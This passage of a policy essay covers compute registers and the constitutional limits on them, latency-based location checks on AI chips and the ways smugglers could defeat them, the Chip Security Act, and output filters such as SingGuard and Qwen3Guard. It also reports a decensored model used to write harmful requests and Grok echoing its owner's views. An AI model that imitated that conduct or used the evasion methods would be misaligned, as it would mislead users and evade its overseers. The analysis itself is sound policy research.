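Under the third-party doctrine, however, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the phone numbers a person dials, which the telephone company records. Lu expects it to cover usage logs, payment details and the amount of compute a customer buys, but not encrypted training data.

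The result suits a compute register well, because it leaves the total number of operations unprotected. But it also leaves unprotected the identity details that a KYC check collects. Foreign customers may have even less protection. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a foreigner's property abroad, and how that applies to a foreigner's data on American servers is unsettled.

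Cloud providers could also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it. The government can usually require a business to disclose plain facts. But Lu expects courts to be stricter about a duty to report whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks, because that is a judgement. Lu thinks a duty to write software that breaks the provider's own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI unlocked the phone another way before the courts resolved the question. The First Amendment analysis is less secure than the analysis of searches, because courts protect code that expresses ideas but disagree about whether to protect code that only performs a function.

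Lu recommends that governments ask only for objective usage figures and transaction data, and only from a limited set of companies. Privacy-preserving software could confirm that a customer complies without revealing anything else, and chips could report how much work they did and where. Lu concedes that a regulator who receives less information learns less about danger, and that the easiest things to measure may not track risk.

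### When a list becomes a licence

Limits on searches protect a workload's contents, but they do not stop a government from forbidding the workload altogether. To do that, the government needs the power to refuse a listing on the register. Secrecy and bad criteria could also help turn a register into a political licence, but this power matters more.

Secrecy makes abuse harder to notice, but a register can be public and still work as a licence, as China's does. Bad criteria do limited harm if the agency can only collect reports. The 2024 Commerce proposal, as Lu describes it, counted generating misinformation among the malicious uses of a model and let the Commerce Secretary decide which models were capable of such uses. Under a reporting rule, that could have led to some intrusive paperwork. An agency that could also refuse approval could use the same criterion to keep a model off the market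 because officials disliked its answers.

A licence becomes political when the agency can refuse it for reasons unrelated to physical or technical danger. Many licences are harmless, such as those that let aviation regulators ground unsafe aircraft. But once an agency has the power to refuse, officials can easily stretch terms such as "safety" and "public order", or leave an application undecided to avoid giving a reason. A practical test is whether a service may operate while the agency reviews its paperwork. Europe and New York allow this, but China does not allow it for public chatbots.

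A register that requires only notice, not approval, can still do political harm if audience size determines who must register. From 2014 to 2017, Russia made bloggers with more than 3,000 daily readers register with the state media regulator, give up their anonymity and follow many of the rules for mass media. The UN Human Rights Committee considers general registration of journalists incompatible with freedom of expression. A high compute threshold avoids most of this problem, as it does for identity checks.

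There is also a civil liberties case for registers, because a public list lets outsiders watch the powerful. New York's office must publish the names of the developers that file. Without such a list, the public may not know who is building the largest models. China's list has also helped outsiders, as when reporters used the regulators' notices to follow Apple's progress.

The argument is strongest for registers of the state's own use of AI. The EU's AI Act provides for a database in which public authorities must list many of the high-risk systems they use. But entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section the public cannot see.

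## Checking where AI chips are

A company that has smuggled AI chips is unlikely to list them on a register. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a case in which more than 8,000 chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Location verification is meant to produce evidence of where a chip is without relying on its owner's word.

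Most proposals for checking where a chip is measure how long the chip takes to answer a message, rather than using GPS. Satellite signals are weak inside a data centre, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that they are also easy to fake. Researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment.

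### From a delay to a distance

The check needs a trusted server at a known location and a chip with a secret key in its hardware.

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature. This confirms which chip answered and that nobody prepared the reply in advance.
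4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go out and come back:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. This is only an upper limit, because a chip in the next building could take just as long to respond over a slow network.

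Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km and can't be in China.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), whoever controls the machine can add delay but can't make the signal travel faster. A regulator would therefore ask for proof that a chip is close to a permitted place, and treat failure to provide it as a reason to investigate.

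*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes using more servers to narrow the area. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from the one in Singapore, gets its reply in 2.4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 240 km of Kuala Lumpur as well as within 200 km of Singapore. The two circles overlap in an area about a quarter the size of the Singapore circle.

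Tiny delays limit the precision of the estimate, because a third of a millisecond that the server can't account for adds about 20 miles (32 km) to it. Internet traffic also takes detours. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km, by way of Munich and Helsinki, to cover a distance of about 7,500 km.

Location checks can place a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* were much less accurate, placing one chip to within 79 km in a region with many servers and another to within 298 km where the nearest server was farther away.

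A circle with a radius of 20 miles covers about twice the area of Greater London. That is easily precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or China, but not to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. With fewer servers, the method could fail near a border. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which are only about 100 km apart.

### How a smuggler could cheat

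A system can be more precise if it assumes that messages travel at normal internet speeds. But a smuggler with a private fibre line can send messages faster than that, which makes a chip look closer to the server than it is. The server could instead assume that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. IAPS's experiments suggest that the check would then often fail to confirm the location of chips whose owners had reported it truthfully, perhaps more than half the time.

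A smuggler might also extract the chip's key and install it in a machine in Singapore, or take over one of the trusted servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that the method misses diversion during shipping, because a chip in a crate can't respond. US authorities have reportedly dealt with this by hiding tracking devices in some high-risk shipments (Reason, *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*, 2025).

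Physical inspections have weaknesses too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment that accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of sending servers to China and showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Timed replies are also cheap. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. It still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results, and wants a certified third party to run the servers.

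### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, already has software that estimates where its chips are. It presented the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing large numbers of chips. The owner installs a program that reports each chip's power use, temperature, workload and errors. Nvidia said the program could only read this information, not change how a chip works.

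The product, Fleet Intelligence, estimates location from these server readings and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It also relies on signed reports from the chips. Voltgrid News says only Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support these reports.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's stated aim is to combat "possible smuggling and diversion". The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly a quarter as many as smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies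 that refuse.

In about a year, an optional tool became a condition of purchase for one group of customers, without a new law requiring it. Nvidia announced this three days before its chief executive was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee, while Congress was considering a law on the same subject. This looks like the effect of political pressure on an operator, although Nvidia also had commercial reasons to deal with smuggling.

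Customers can use the software to prove their chips' location to BIS, the export-control agency, in an audit. Nvidia has not said whether it will share data with BIS in other circumstances. A government could be more interested in the software's readings of how busy the chips are than in where they are. A long, steady load across thousands of chips may well be a training run, though the readings don't show what a chip is computing.

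### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a version in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House version unanimously in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) is much milder than Huizenga's original *Chip Security Act*.

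| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | A reliable way to check for illegal diversion |
| Checks on workloads | Officials must study them | Not mentioned |
| Changing how smuggled chips work | Officials must study it | Not mentioned |
| Reasons for adding mechanisms later | Include any national security or foreign policy objective | Mainly compliance, detecting smuggling and US technology leadership |
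| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The act does not direct officials to require them |

The June text accepts regular audits at the data centre, or regular statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. It also accepts timed replies to a trusted server, and any other method the Commerce Secretary finds convincing. Depending on what the Commerce Department decides, an exporter might never have to install location software.

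The bill states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (A geofencing mechanism stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.) This clause doesn't stop the Secretary from requiring one, and the same passage leaves powers under other export laws intact. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, therefore overstates the clause when it says that the bill "explicitly forbids" these mechanisms.

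The June text no longer mentions workload checks, but it requires officials to study "any other method" they consider appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. A future Secretary could therefore have workload checks studied without going to Congress.

Two other clauses matter more for political control. The first defines a "destination of concern" as a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary chooses, so the list could change quickly. The second lets the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, which would give a government much more information than a single timed reply.

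The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026, and its final wording may differ from the June text. By mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares with the Senate committee's version. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that the Act was still part of the negotiations on November 18, with the final text due in December. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

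### The argument over backdoors

Supporters say a location check reveals very little. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes a software update that locates a chip to within about 50 miles and gives nobody hidden access to it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a check that could reveal even less, in which the chip measures its own distance from a server and then proves only that it is somewhere in a permitted area.

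In August 2025, Nvidia argued that kill switches would give hackers a way in and that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This argument is strong against kill switches but weaker against location checks that use timed replies. Those checks still add software that holds keys and communicates with outside servers, and a flaw in that software could affect every chip that runs it. Under the June text, officials must assess this risk before they add stronger mechanisms.

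Others doubt that knowing a chip's location would be very useful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is fair for remote use, which the November 2026 export rule addresses by other means. It matters less for smuggling, because a chip found in the wrong country is evidence of a violation regardless of who is using it.

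In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes the story from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Still, the account is easy to believe, because Nvidia now requires some customers to run this kind of software as a condition of sale.

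China objects for a different reason. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so the complaint was partly self-serving. But a foreign buyer would struggle to confirm that location software only tracks location. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks whether such controls would preserve global trust in American technology.

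### The Clipper chip

Nvidia compared kill switches to the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993. The National Security Agency had designed the chip to encrypt phone calls while letting the government decrypt them. With each call, the chip sent its own identifier and an encrypted copy of the call's key. Two government agencies each held half of the secret needed to unlock that copy. Investigators with legal authorisation could combine the halves and listen in.

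In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could forge the block. Its only protection was a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try random blocks until one passed. This gave the user strong encryption without giving the government a usable key. Few people bought Clipper phones anyway, and foreign customers had little reason to want a device that the US government could unlock. The project had ended by 1996.

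As with Clipper, determined users may find a way round a location check, and foreign customers may buy other chips. But the check would give the government only a machine's rough location, estimated from how long it takes to reply, whereas Clipper would have exposed private conversations. Somebody who steals a chip's signing key can impersonate the chip but can't read the data on it. Clipper is a much better precedent for a system that reads workloads or turns chips off, because somebody would hold a secret that gives access to other people's machines or stops them.

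### Four powers over a chip

A government could have the power to locate a chip, read its workload, limit it (for instance by slowing its connections to other chips) or disable it. People in this dispute often fail to distinguish these four powers. The table shows what a government might do with each.

| Power | To a foreign state | To a company | To a dissident group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Find smuggled chips and estimate the state's computing power | Catch illegal resale | Very little, unless the group owns data-centre chips |
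| Reading the workload | Spy on military or government work | Take trade secrets and customers' data | Read what members ask a model |
| Limiting | Slow the state's AI development during a dispute | Put pressure on it to change a policy | Degrade a service the group relies on |
| Disabling | Shut down public services along with military ones | Put it out of business | Take the group's tools offline, along with other customers' |

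Reading a chip's workloads threatens individual critics most, because it could expose what they write. Limiting or disabling chips is a poor way to target a small group, since one data-centre chip may serve thousands of customers at once. A government that wanted to silence one newspaper would find it easier to have the cloud provider close the newspaper's account.

Remote disabling can be used as a weapon against a state or a company. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and shipped some of it to Chechnya. The machines would not start when they arrived, because somebody had locked them remotely. Most people would approve of that use, but the same lock would work just as well on machines that a customer had paid for.

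A location check doesn't include any of the other three powers, though it makes some of them easier to add. IAPS describes "region locking", which would combine a location check with a way to disable or slow any chip that could not prove its location, much as some printers reject cartridges from another region. The idea has had support in Congress, where Foster planned a bill in 2025 to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The June text moved in the other direction, probably in part because the industry objected.

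Tracking data-centre chips also reveals much less about people than tracking their phones does. A phone goes where its owner goes, so its movements can show that somebody attended a protest or met a journalist. A mobile network can locate a phone to within 50 to 500 metres in most cities, according to IAPS. An AI chip may stay in the same rack for years while the people who use it are on another continent, so even its exact address would not show who they are.

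A repressive government could still copy the technique to look for unapproved computing clusters, such as one that offers the public an uncensored chatbot. The technique would help little with large data centres inside the country, because the government could find those from their electricity bills and send inspectors.

The danger to individuals would grow if governments extended the checks to ordinary devices. The June text excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Without that exclusion, the same timed reply could show which city a dissident's laptop was in.

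## Filters on what a model may say

Developers control a model's answers at three points: when they choose the text it learns from, when they train it to prefer some answers to others, and while people are using it. Ball and Hackemann compare these points by how much access, money and skill somebody would need to misuse each one. The last five rows of the table give their ratings.

| | Choosing the training text | Training on preferences or principles | Controls at the time of use |
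|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Lists of banned words and sites, programs that sort documents | Human ratings or written principles | Hidden instructions, a filter's policy |
| What changes | What the model knows | How the model tends to answer | What reaches the user |
| Access needed | The original training process | The model's internal numbers | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
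| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of changing it | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

### From the training text to the finished answer

Developers clean text before training a model on it. They remove duplicates, personal details and pornographic sites. To do this, they use lists of banned words and web addresses, or a classifier, which is a program that sorts text into categories. A word list can remove most mentions of a particular event, but removing a viewpoint takes a classifier that recognises it in any wording. Better language models are making such classifiers easier to build. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies start censoring at this stage, by filtering out "problematic" information and compiling a set of sensitive keywords.

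A model can't repeat information missing from its training data unless someone supplies it later. To restore that knowledge fully, a developer has to train the model on the missing text. A user could paste an article about an omitted event into the conversation, but would first have to know that the event happened.

The next stage turns a program that continues text into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that the second model scores its answers higher. Whoever recruits and briefs the raters strongly influences what counts as a good answer. China's regulator has reportedly given companies quotas of questions that their models must refuse.

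Other methods rely on a written document instead of ratings. In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", the model uses a list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" teaches a model to reason about a policy before it answers. A developer who wants different behaviour can edit the document instead of collecting new ratings.

This kind of training leaves much of the model's knowledge in place, so further training or a clever prompt can recover it. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) used a "decensored" model, one with its refusals removed, to write harmful requests for research.

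Controls applied when a model is used don't change the model itself. One is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users don't normally see. Editing it takes minutes and costs almost nothing. The other is an added filter, often a classifier. Removing either restores the model's earlier behaviour, so an operator can quickly undo the change when people start asking questions.

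A filter can also shape a model during training. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a filter from the Chinese company Alibaba can score a model's answers during training as well as block them afterwards. If somebody added a political category to the filter, a model trained with it could learn to avoid that subject, even for users who downloaded the model and ran it without the filter.

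### One filter, two policies

*SingGuard* (2026) describes a filter that, like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, takes its policy as an input. The filter comes from Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, and checks images as well as text. It labels each message "safe" or "unsafe" and names the rule that an unsafe message broke. A new list of rules completely replaces the default one, so the filter may pass a harm that the new list leaves out.

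Suppose an operator gives the filter a single rule against instructions for making weapons, then replaces it with a single rule against insulting the head of state. If the filter follows its rules correctly, these two messages swap verdicts:

| Message | Rule against weapon-making | Rule against insulting the head of state |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I build a pipe bomb?" | Unsafe | Safe |
| "Write a limerick about our vain president." | Safe | Unsafe |

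Switching from one column to the other requires no retraining. Ant Group's engineers trained the filter to handle such changes by showing it the same message under different rules, with the correct verdict changed to match. It is still far from reliable, since it was right about 74 percent of the time when tests changed the rules, compared with 65 percent for a general-purpose model of similar type. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform one that reads a policy. A censor who edits the policy therefore gets a rough filter immediately and could train a better one later.

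An operator of SingGuard wouldn't need to edit its rules to block insults to leaders. The default list covers weapons, sexual content, self-harm and "politically sensitive content", which includes insults to political leaders, malicious caricatures of them, illegal protests, and advocacy of fundamental change to a political system. The political category also includes personal threats against officials, which any service might reasonably block. A foreign company that installed the filter for its weapons rules without reading the rest of the list would also get the political rules.

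Training on written principles allows the same swap. A developer has the model draft an answer, criticise the draft against a principle and rewrite it. Further training then rewards whichever of two answers fits the principle better. A model trained to "choose the answer that gives less help to someone building a weapon" learns to decline the pipe-bomb question. Replacing that principle with "choose the answer that shows more respect for the head of state" would teach it to decline the limerick. The developer could use the same procedure for both, but would want different practice questions.

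A filter may flag more political speech than its written definition covers. Alibaba's filter, Qwen3Guard, has a category for "politically sensitive topics" alongside those for violence and self-harm, but the definition covers only deliberate and demonstrable falsehoods that could deceive the public or cause social harm. Chu and colleagues, who work for a Taiwanese telecoms company, tested the filter's strict mode on 532 harmless prompts from Taiwan. It wrongly flagged 21, of which 18 were about politics. One was a request for a chatbot to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine, which does not seem to contain a demonstrable falsehood. The sample is small, and Taiwanese annotators decided which prompts were harmless.

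The same researchers adapted another filter, from Meta, to Taiwan by retraining it on about 16,000 local examples with a single graphics processor. This raised the share of harmful prompts it caught from 56 percent to 94 percent and cut its false alarms from 2.6 percent of harmless prompts to 0.2 percent. A version trained on only about 1,100 examples did nearly as well. Chu and colleagues kept Meta's general categories, so their experiment measures what it takes to move a filter's boundaries, not to add a political subject. Their filter flags ordinary political talk less often than Qwen3Guard does, but a government agency with the same modest budget could train a stricter one.

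### Rare threats and common criticism

Weapons requests are harder to filter than political ones because hardly anyone asks a chatbot how to build a weapon. On a service with 10 million chats a day, a weapons filter that catches 95 percent of its targets and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else would wrongly flag about 10,000 chats a day.

If 1 chat in 100,000 is dangerous, there are 100 dangerous chats a day and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 0.1 percent of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000 harmless chats. The share of flags that are right is:

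95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9 percent

Now the operator points the same filter at criticism of the country's leader, and 1 chat in 100 contains some. The filter catches 95,000 of the 100,000 critical chats and wrongly flags about 9,900 others:

95,000 ÷ (95,000 + 9,900) ≈ 91 percent

The filter is equally accurate in both cases, but its target is a thousand times more common in the second. With these error rates, half the flags are right when about 1 chat in 950 contains the target. Anastasopoulos and Lian used similar arithmetic to explain why AI is poor at finding a regime's unknown opponents. But when a censor targets something that many people say, most of the flags are correct.

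*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that would have refused 0.05 percent of the real queries Anthropic tested it on in December 2025. At a hypothetical 10 million queries a day, that is 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of those 10 million queries were dangerous, at least 98 percent of the refusals would be mistakes. Anthropic saves compute by checking in two steps. A lightweight first check passed about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a more careful one.

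A filter's misses also matter less for censorship than for safety. The imaginary filter misses five dangerous chats a day, any of which might help somebody build a weapon. It also misses 5,000 chats a day that criticize the government, but a government can tolerate that if it only wants criticism to be less common.

The censor's advantage shrinks if criticism is harder to recognise than a bomb recipe. People who expect censorship use irony, puns and nicknames, and a censor can respond by blocking too much. After a microphone picked up Xi Jinping talking about people living to 150, a user of WeChat, China's main messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about "immortality". The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A filter that crude would probably also block discussions of fantasy novels, but a state censor can tolerate such mistakes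 more easily than a company with paying customers can.

### Yi-large's vanishing answer

In 2024, *Financial Times* journalists watched Yi-large, a model from the Chinese start-up 01.AI, produce an answer critical of Xi before a refusal replaced it. Ball and Hackemann infer that the finished answer had triggered a keyword filter or a classifier added on top of the model.

The chatbot of DeepSeek, another Chinese company, has done much the same. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which the chatbot began to list China's Nobel laureates, and the whole text vanished as soon as the letters "Liu" appeared. Liu Xiaobo, a jailed dissident, won the Peace Prize in 2010.

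The models in both cases evidently had the information, so their answers were censored at the time of use. Users could tell because they saw the answer before it disappeared. Newer filters may leave no such trace. One version of Qwen3Guard checks each word fragment as the model produces it and can stop an answer partway. Alibaba designed it to keep harmful partial answers from reaching users, which makes sense for bomb instructions, but the same design would make political censorship harder to notice.

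### Grok and its owner

Private owners can steer a model's political answers without any censorship law. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a case involving Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that posts many of its replies publicly on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found in its reasoning an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump did. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added the instruction without Musk's involvement, and the company removed it. Trump was president at the time and Musk was one of his advisers, so the instruction shielded people in power from criticism, although there is no sign that the government asked for it.

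In May, Grok started to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to questions about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Ball and Hackemann treat the episode as a purposeful realignment to promote Musk's agenda. Their reading goes further than the evidence, because although somebody wrote the instruction deliberately, xAI did not say who.

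In July, after Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", xAI officially instructed it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. A new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update, according to a programmer quoted in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. xAI blamed outdated instructions that had slipped into the system and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

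The next version, Grok 4, searched for Musk's opinions before it answered some controversial questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, the model had inferred it should agree with its owner. xAI then instructed Grok to reach its own conclusions instead of relying on Musk's stated beliefs. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* notes that xAI kept the "politically incorrect" line.

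These side effects make the system prompt a clumsy tool for propaganda, because a sentence about one subject can change answers on many others, including ones its author never considered. But Grok's replies were public, which made the changes unusually easy to spot. If the edits had affected only private conversations, outsiders would have had far fewer replies to compare.

### Does better alignment help censors?

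Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment research, the effort to make AI behave as people intend, gives censors better and better tools. Filters do now need less computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's filter added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. A year later, the company found that a new version needed 3.5 percent of the extra computing the previous generation had needed. Anthropic built these filters to block questions about weapons, but filtering with less computing helps anyone who can write a policy and train a filter on it.

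Governments can also ban a model, as China has done with Western chatbots, so censorship doesn't depend on alignment methods. But a ban also blocks a model's useful answers, and China still needs a way to control the domestic chatbots it allows. Keyword lists, which are much older than chatbots, would provide some of that control without help from alignment researchers.

Courts offer more protection, at least where judges are independent. Ball and Hackemann expect the American constitution to prevent the government from censoring models, and they point to EU laws against manipulative AI. But the First Amendment may also protect a private owner who slants a model. An American court would probably strike down a law that made Grok ignore criticism of the president, though it might well let xAI give Grok the same instruction voluntarily.

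Reboot's *AI Alignment is Censorship* takes the more radical position that all alignment is censorship because it controls content. This is a fair description of the technique, since the same filter can block a question about pipe bombs and a limerick. But calling both refusals censorship doesn't distinguish a safety measure from the suppression of lawful speech.

Ball and Hackemann count a use as misuse if it violates human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision. The second criterion is broad enough to include a company secretly stopping its chatbot from recommending a competitor, which may be unfair but is hardly political control.

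Ball and Hackemann are right to reject a halt to alignment research, even if their account of the risks is correct. A halt would do little to stop censors, because gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are already free to download and researchers have published the main training methods. It would also do harm beyond helping criminals. Ball and Hackemann cite suicides that they attribute to missing or faulty alignment, and they expect the danger to grow as AI systems act with less human supervision.

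### Audits, rival models and wary users

Ball and Hackemann want developers to show their policies, methods and training data at least to independent auditors. This works well for the two training stages, which change slowly, but less well for system prompts. xAI's outdated instructions were live for 16 hours, so a yearly audit would almost certainly have missed them unless the company kept a record of every change.

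A state that does its own censoring won't cooperate with auditors. Ball and Hackemann therefore also want standard tests that outsiders can run on a model without its developer's help. Existing tests tend to cover a single country, a narrow set of topics or the left-right spectrum. Better tests would make censorship easier to prove, though they couldn't force anyone to stop censoring.

Competition protects users who can switch chatbots. Somebody who distrusted Grok in July 2025 could switch within minutes, but a user in a country that bans the alternatives can't easily do so. Ball and Hackemann also fear that companies will apply the strictest large market's rules to everyone, because separate regional versions are expensive. Filters with replaceable policies make this less likely. Ant Group designed SingGuard for rules that vary by region, so a company could censor its model in China but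 not elsewhere. But replaceable policies also make it cheaper to satisfy each new government that asks for censorship.

User awareness is the least convincing remedy. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that even short lessons help people recognise misinformation. But those lessons teach people to judge the text in front of them, and censorship often works by leaving something out. In *The other side of AI safety* (2026), a press release from Ball's university, LMU Munich, Hackemann warns that a model may refuse a question even though it has the knowledge to answer. Knowing this helps users who get a refusal, but not those who get a fluent history of 1989 that omits the Tiananmen massacre.

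## Signed records of where media came from

Unlike a filter, which acts before a model's answer reaches anyone, a provenance record stays with a picture or recording wherever people send it. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe, Microsoft and several other organisations founded in 2021. Some Leica, Nikon and Canon cameras follow the standard, as do Google's Pixel phones and AI services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Viewers may know the records as Content Credentials.

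People who document abuses have good reason to want such records, because officials can now dismiss real footage as an AI fake. *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026), by WITNESS, a human rights group in the coalition, reports that such denial has become a dominant threat in the conflicts the group documents. A signed record helps photographers answer the accusation, but it may also help the police find them.

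### From a statement to a signature

A C2PA record comes about in these steps:

1. A camera or program writes statements about the file, which the standard calls assertions. They can cover the time, the place, the device, the edits and the creator. Every record must at least show whether the file is new or somebody opened an existing one for editing.
2. The program runs the file through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. Changing one pixel produces a completely different string. The program hashes each assertion too, and lists the hashes in a document called the claim.
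3. The program signs the claim with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a certificate authority (an organisation that vouches for identities online) confirms whose key it is.
4. The program may also ask an outside server for a signed timestamp.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hashes, checks the signature and looks for the certificate authority on a list of trusted ones.

Each program that edits the file can add a record of its own, linked to the earlier ones.

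A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has changed the record since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that the signature does not show that the statements in the record are true. Somebody can point a camera that nobody has tampered with at a screen displaying a fake, and the camera will sign the recording.

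### One protest photograph

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of police beating a demonstrator, edits it at home and sends it to a foreign news site. The table shows what could leak along the way.

| | Name | Place | Time | Device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera signs the picture | Only if the photographer entered one | GPS position, if switched on | Moment of capture | Model, and a certificate that may recur on other pictures |
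| A server timestamps the signature | No | Rough location, from the internet address | Moment of signing | Internet address |
| Editing software exports the picture | Account name, if the software adds it | Position carried over from the camera | Time of the edits | Program used |
| The news site publishes it | Any name the editors left in | Any position they left in | Any times they left in | Any device details they left in |
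| A reader checks it | No | The reader's rough location | Time of the check | The reader's internet address |

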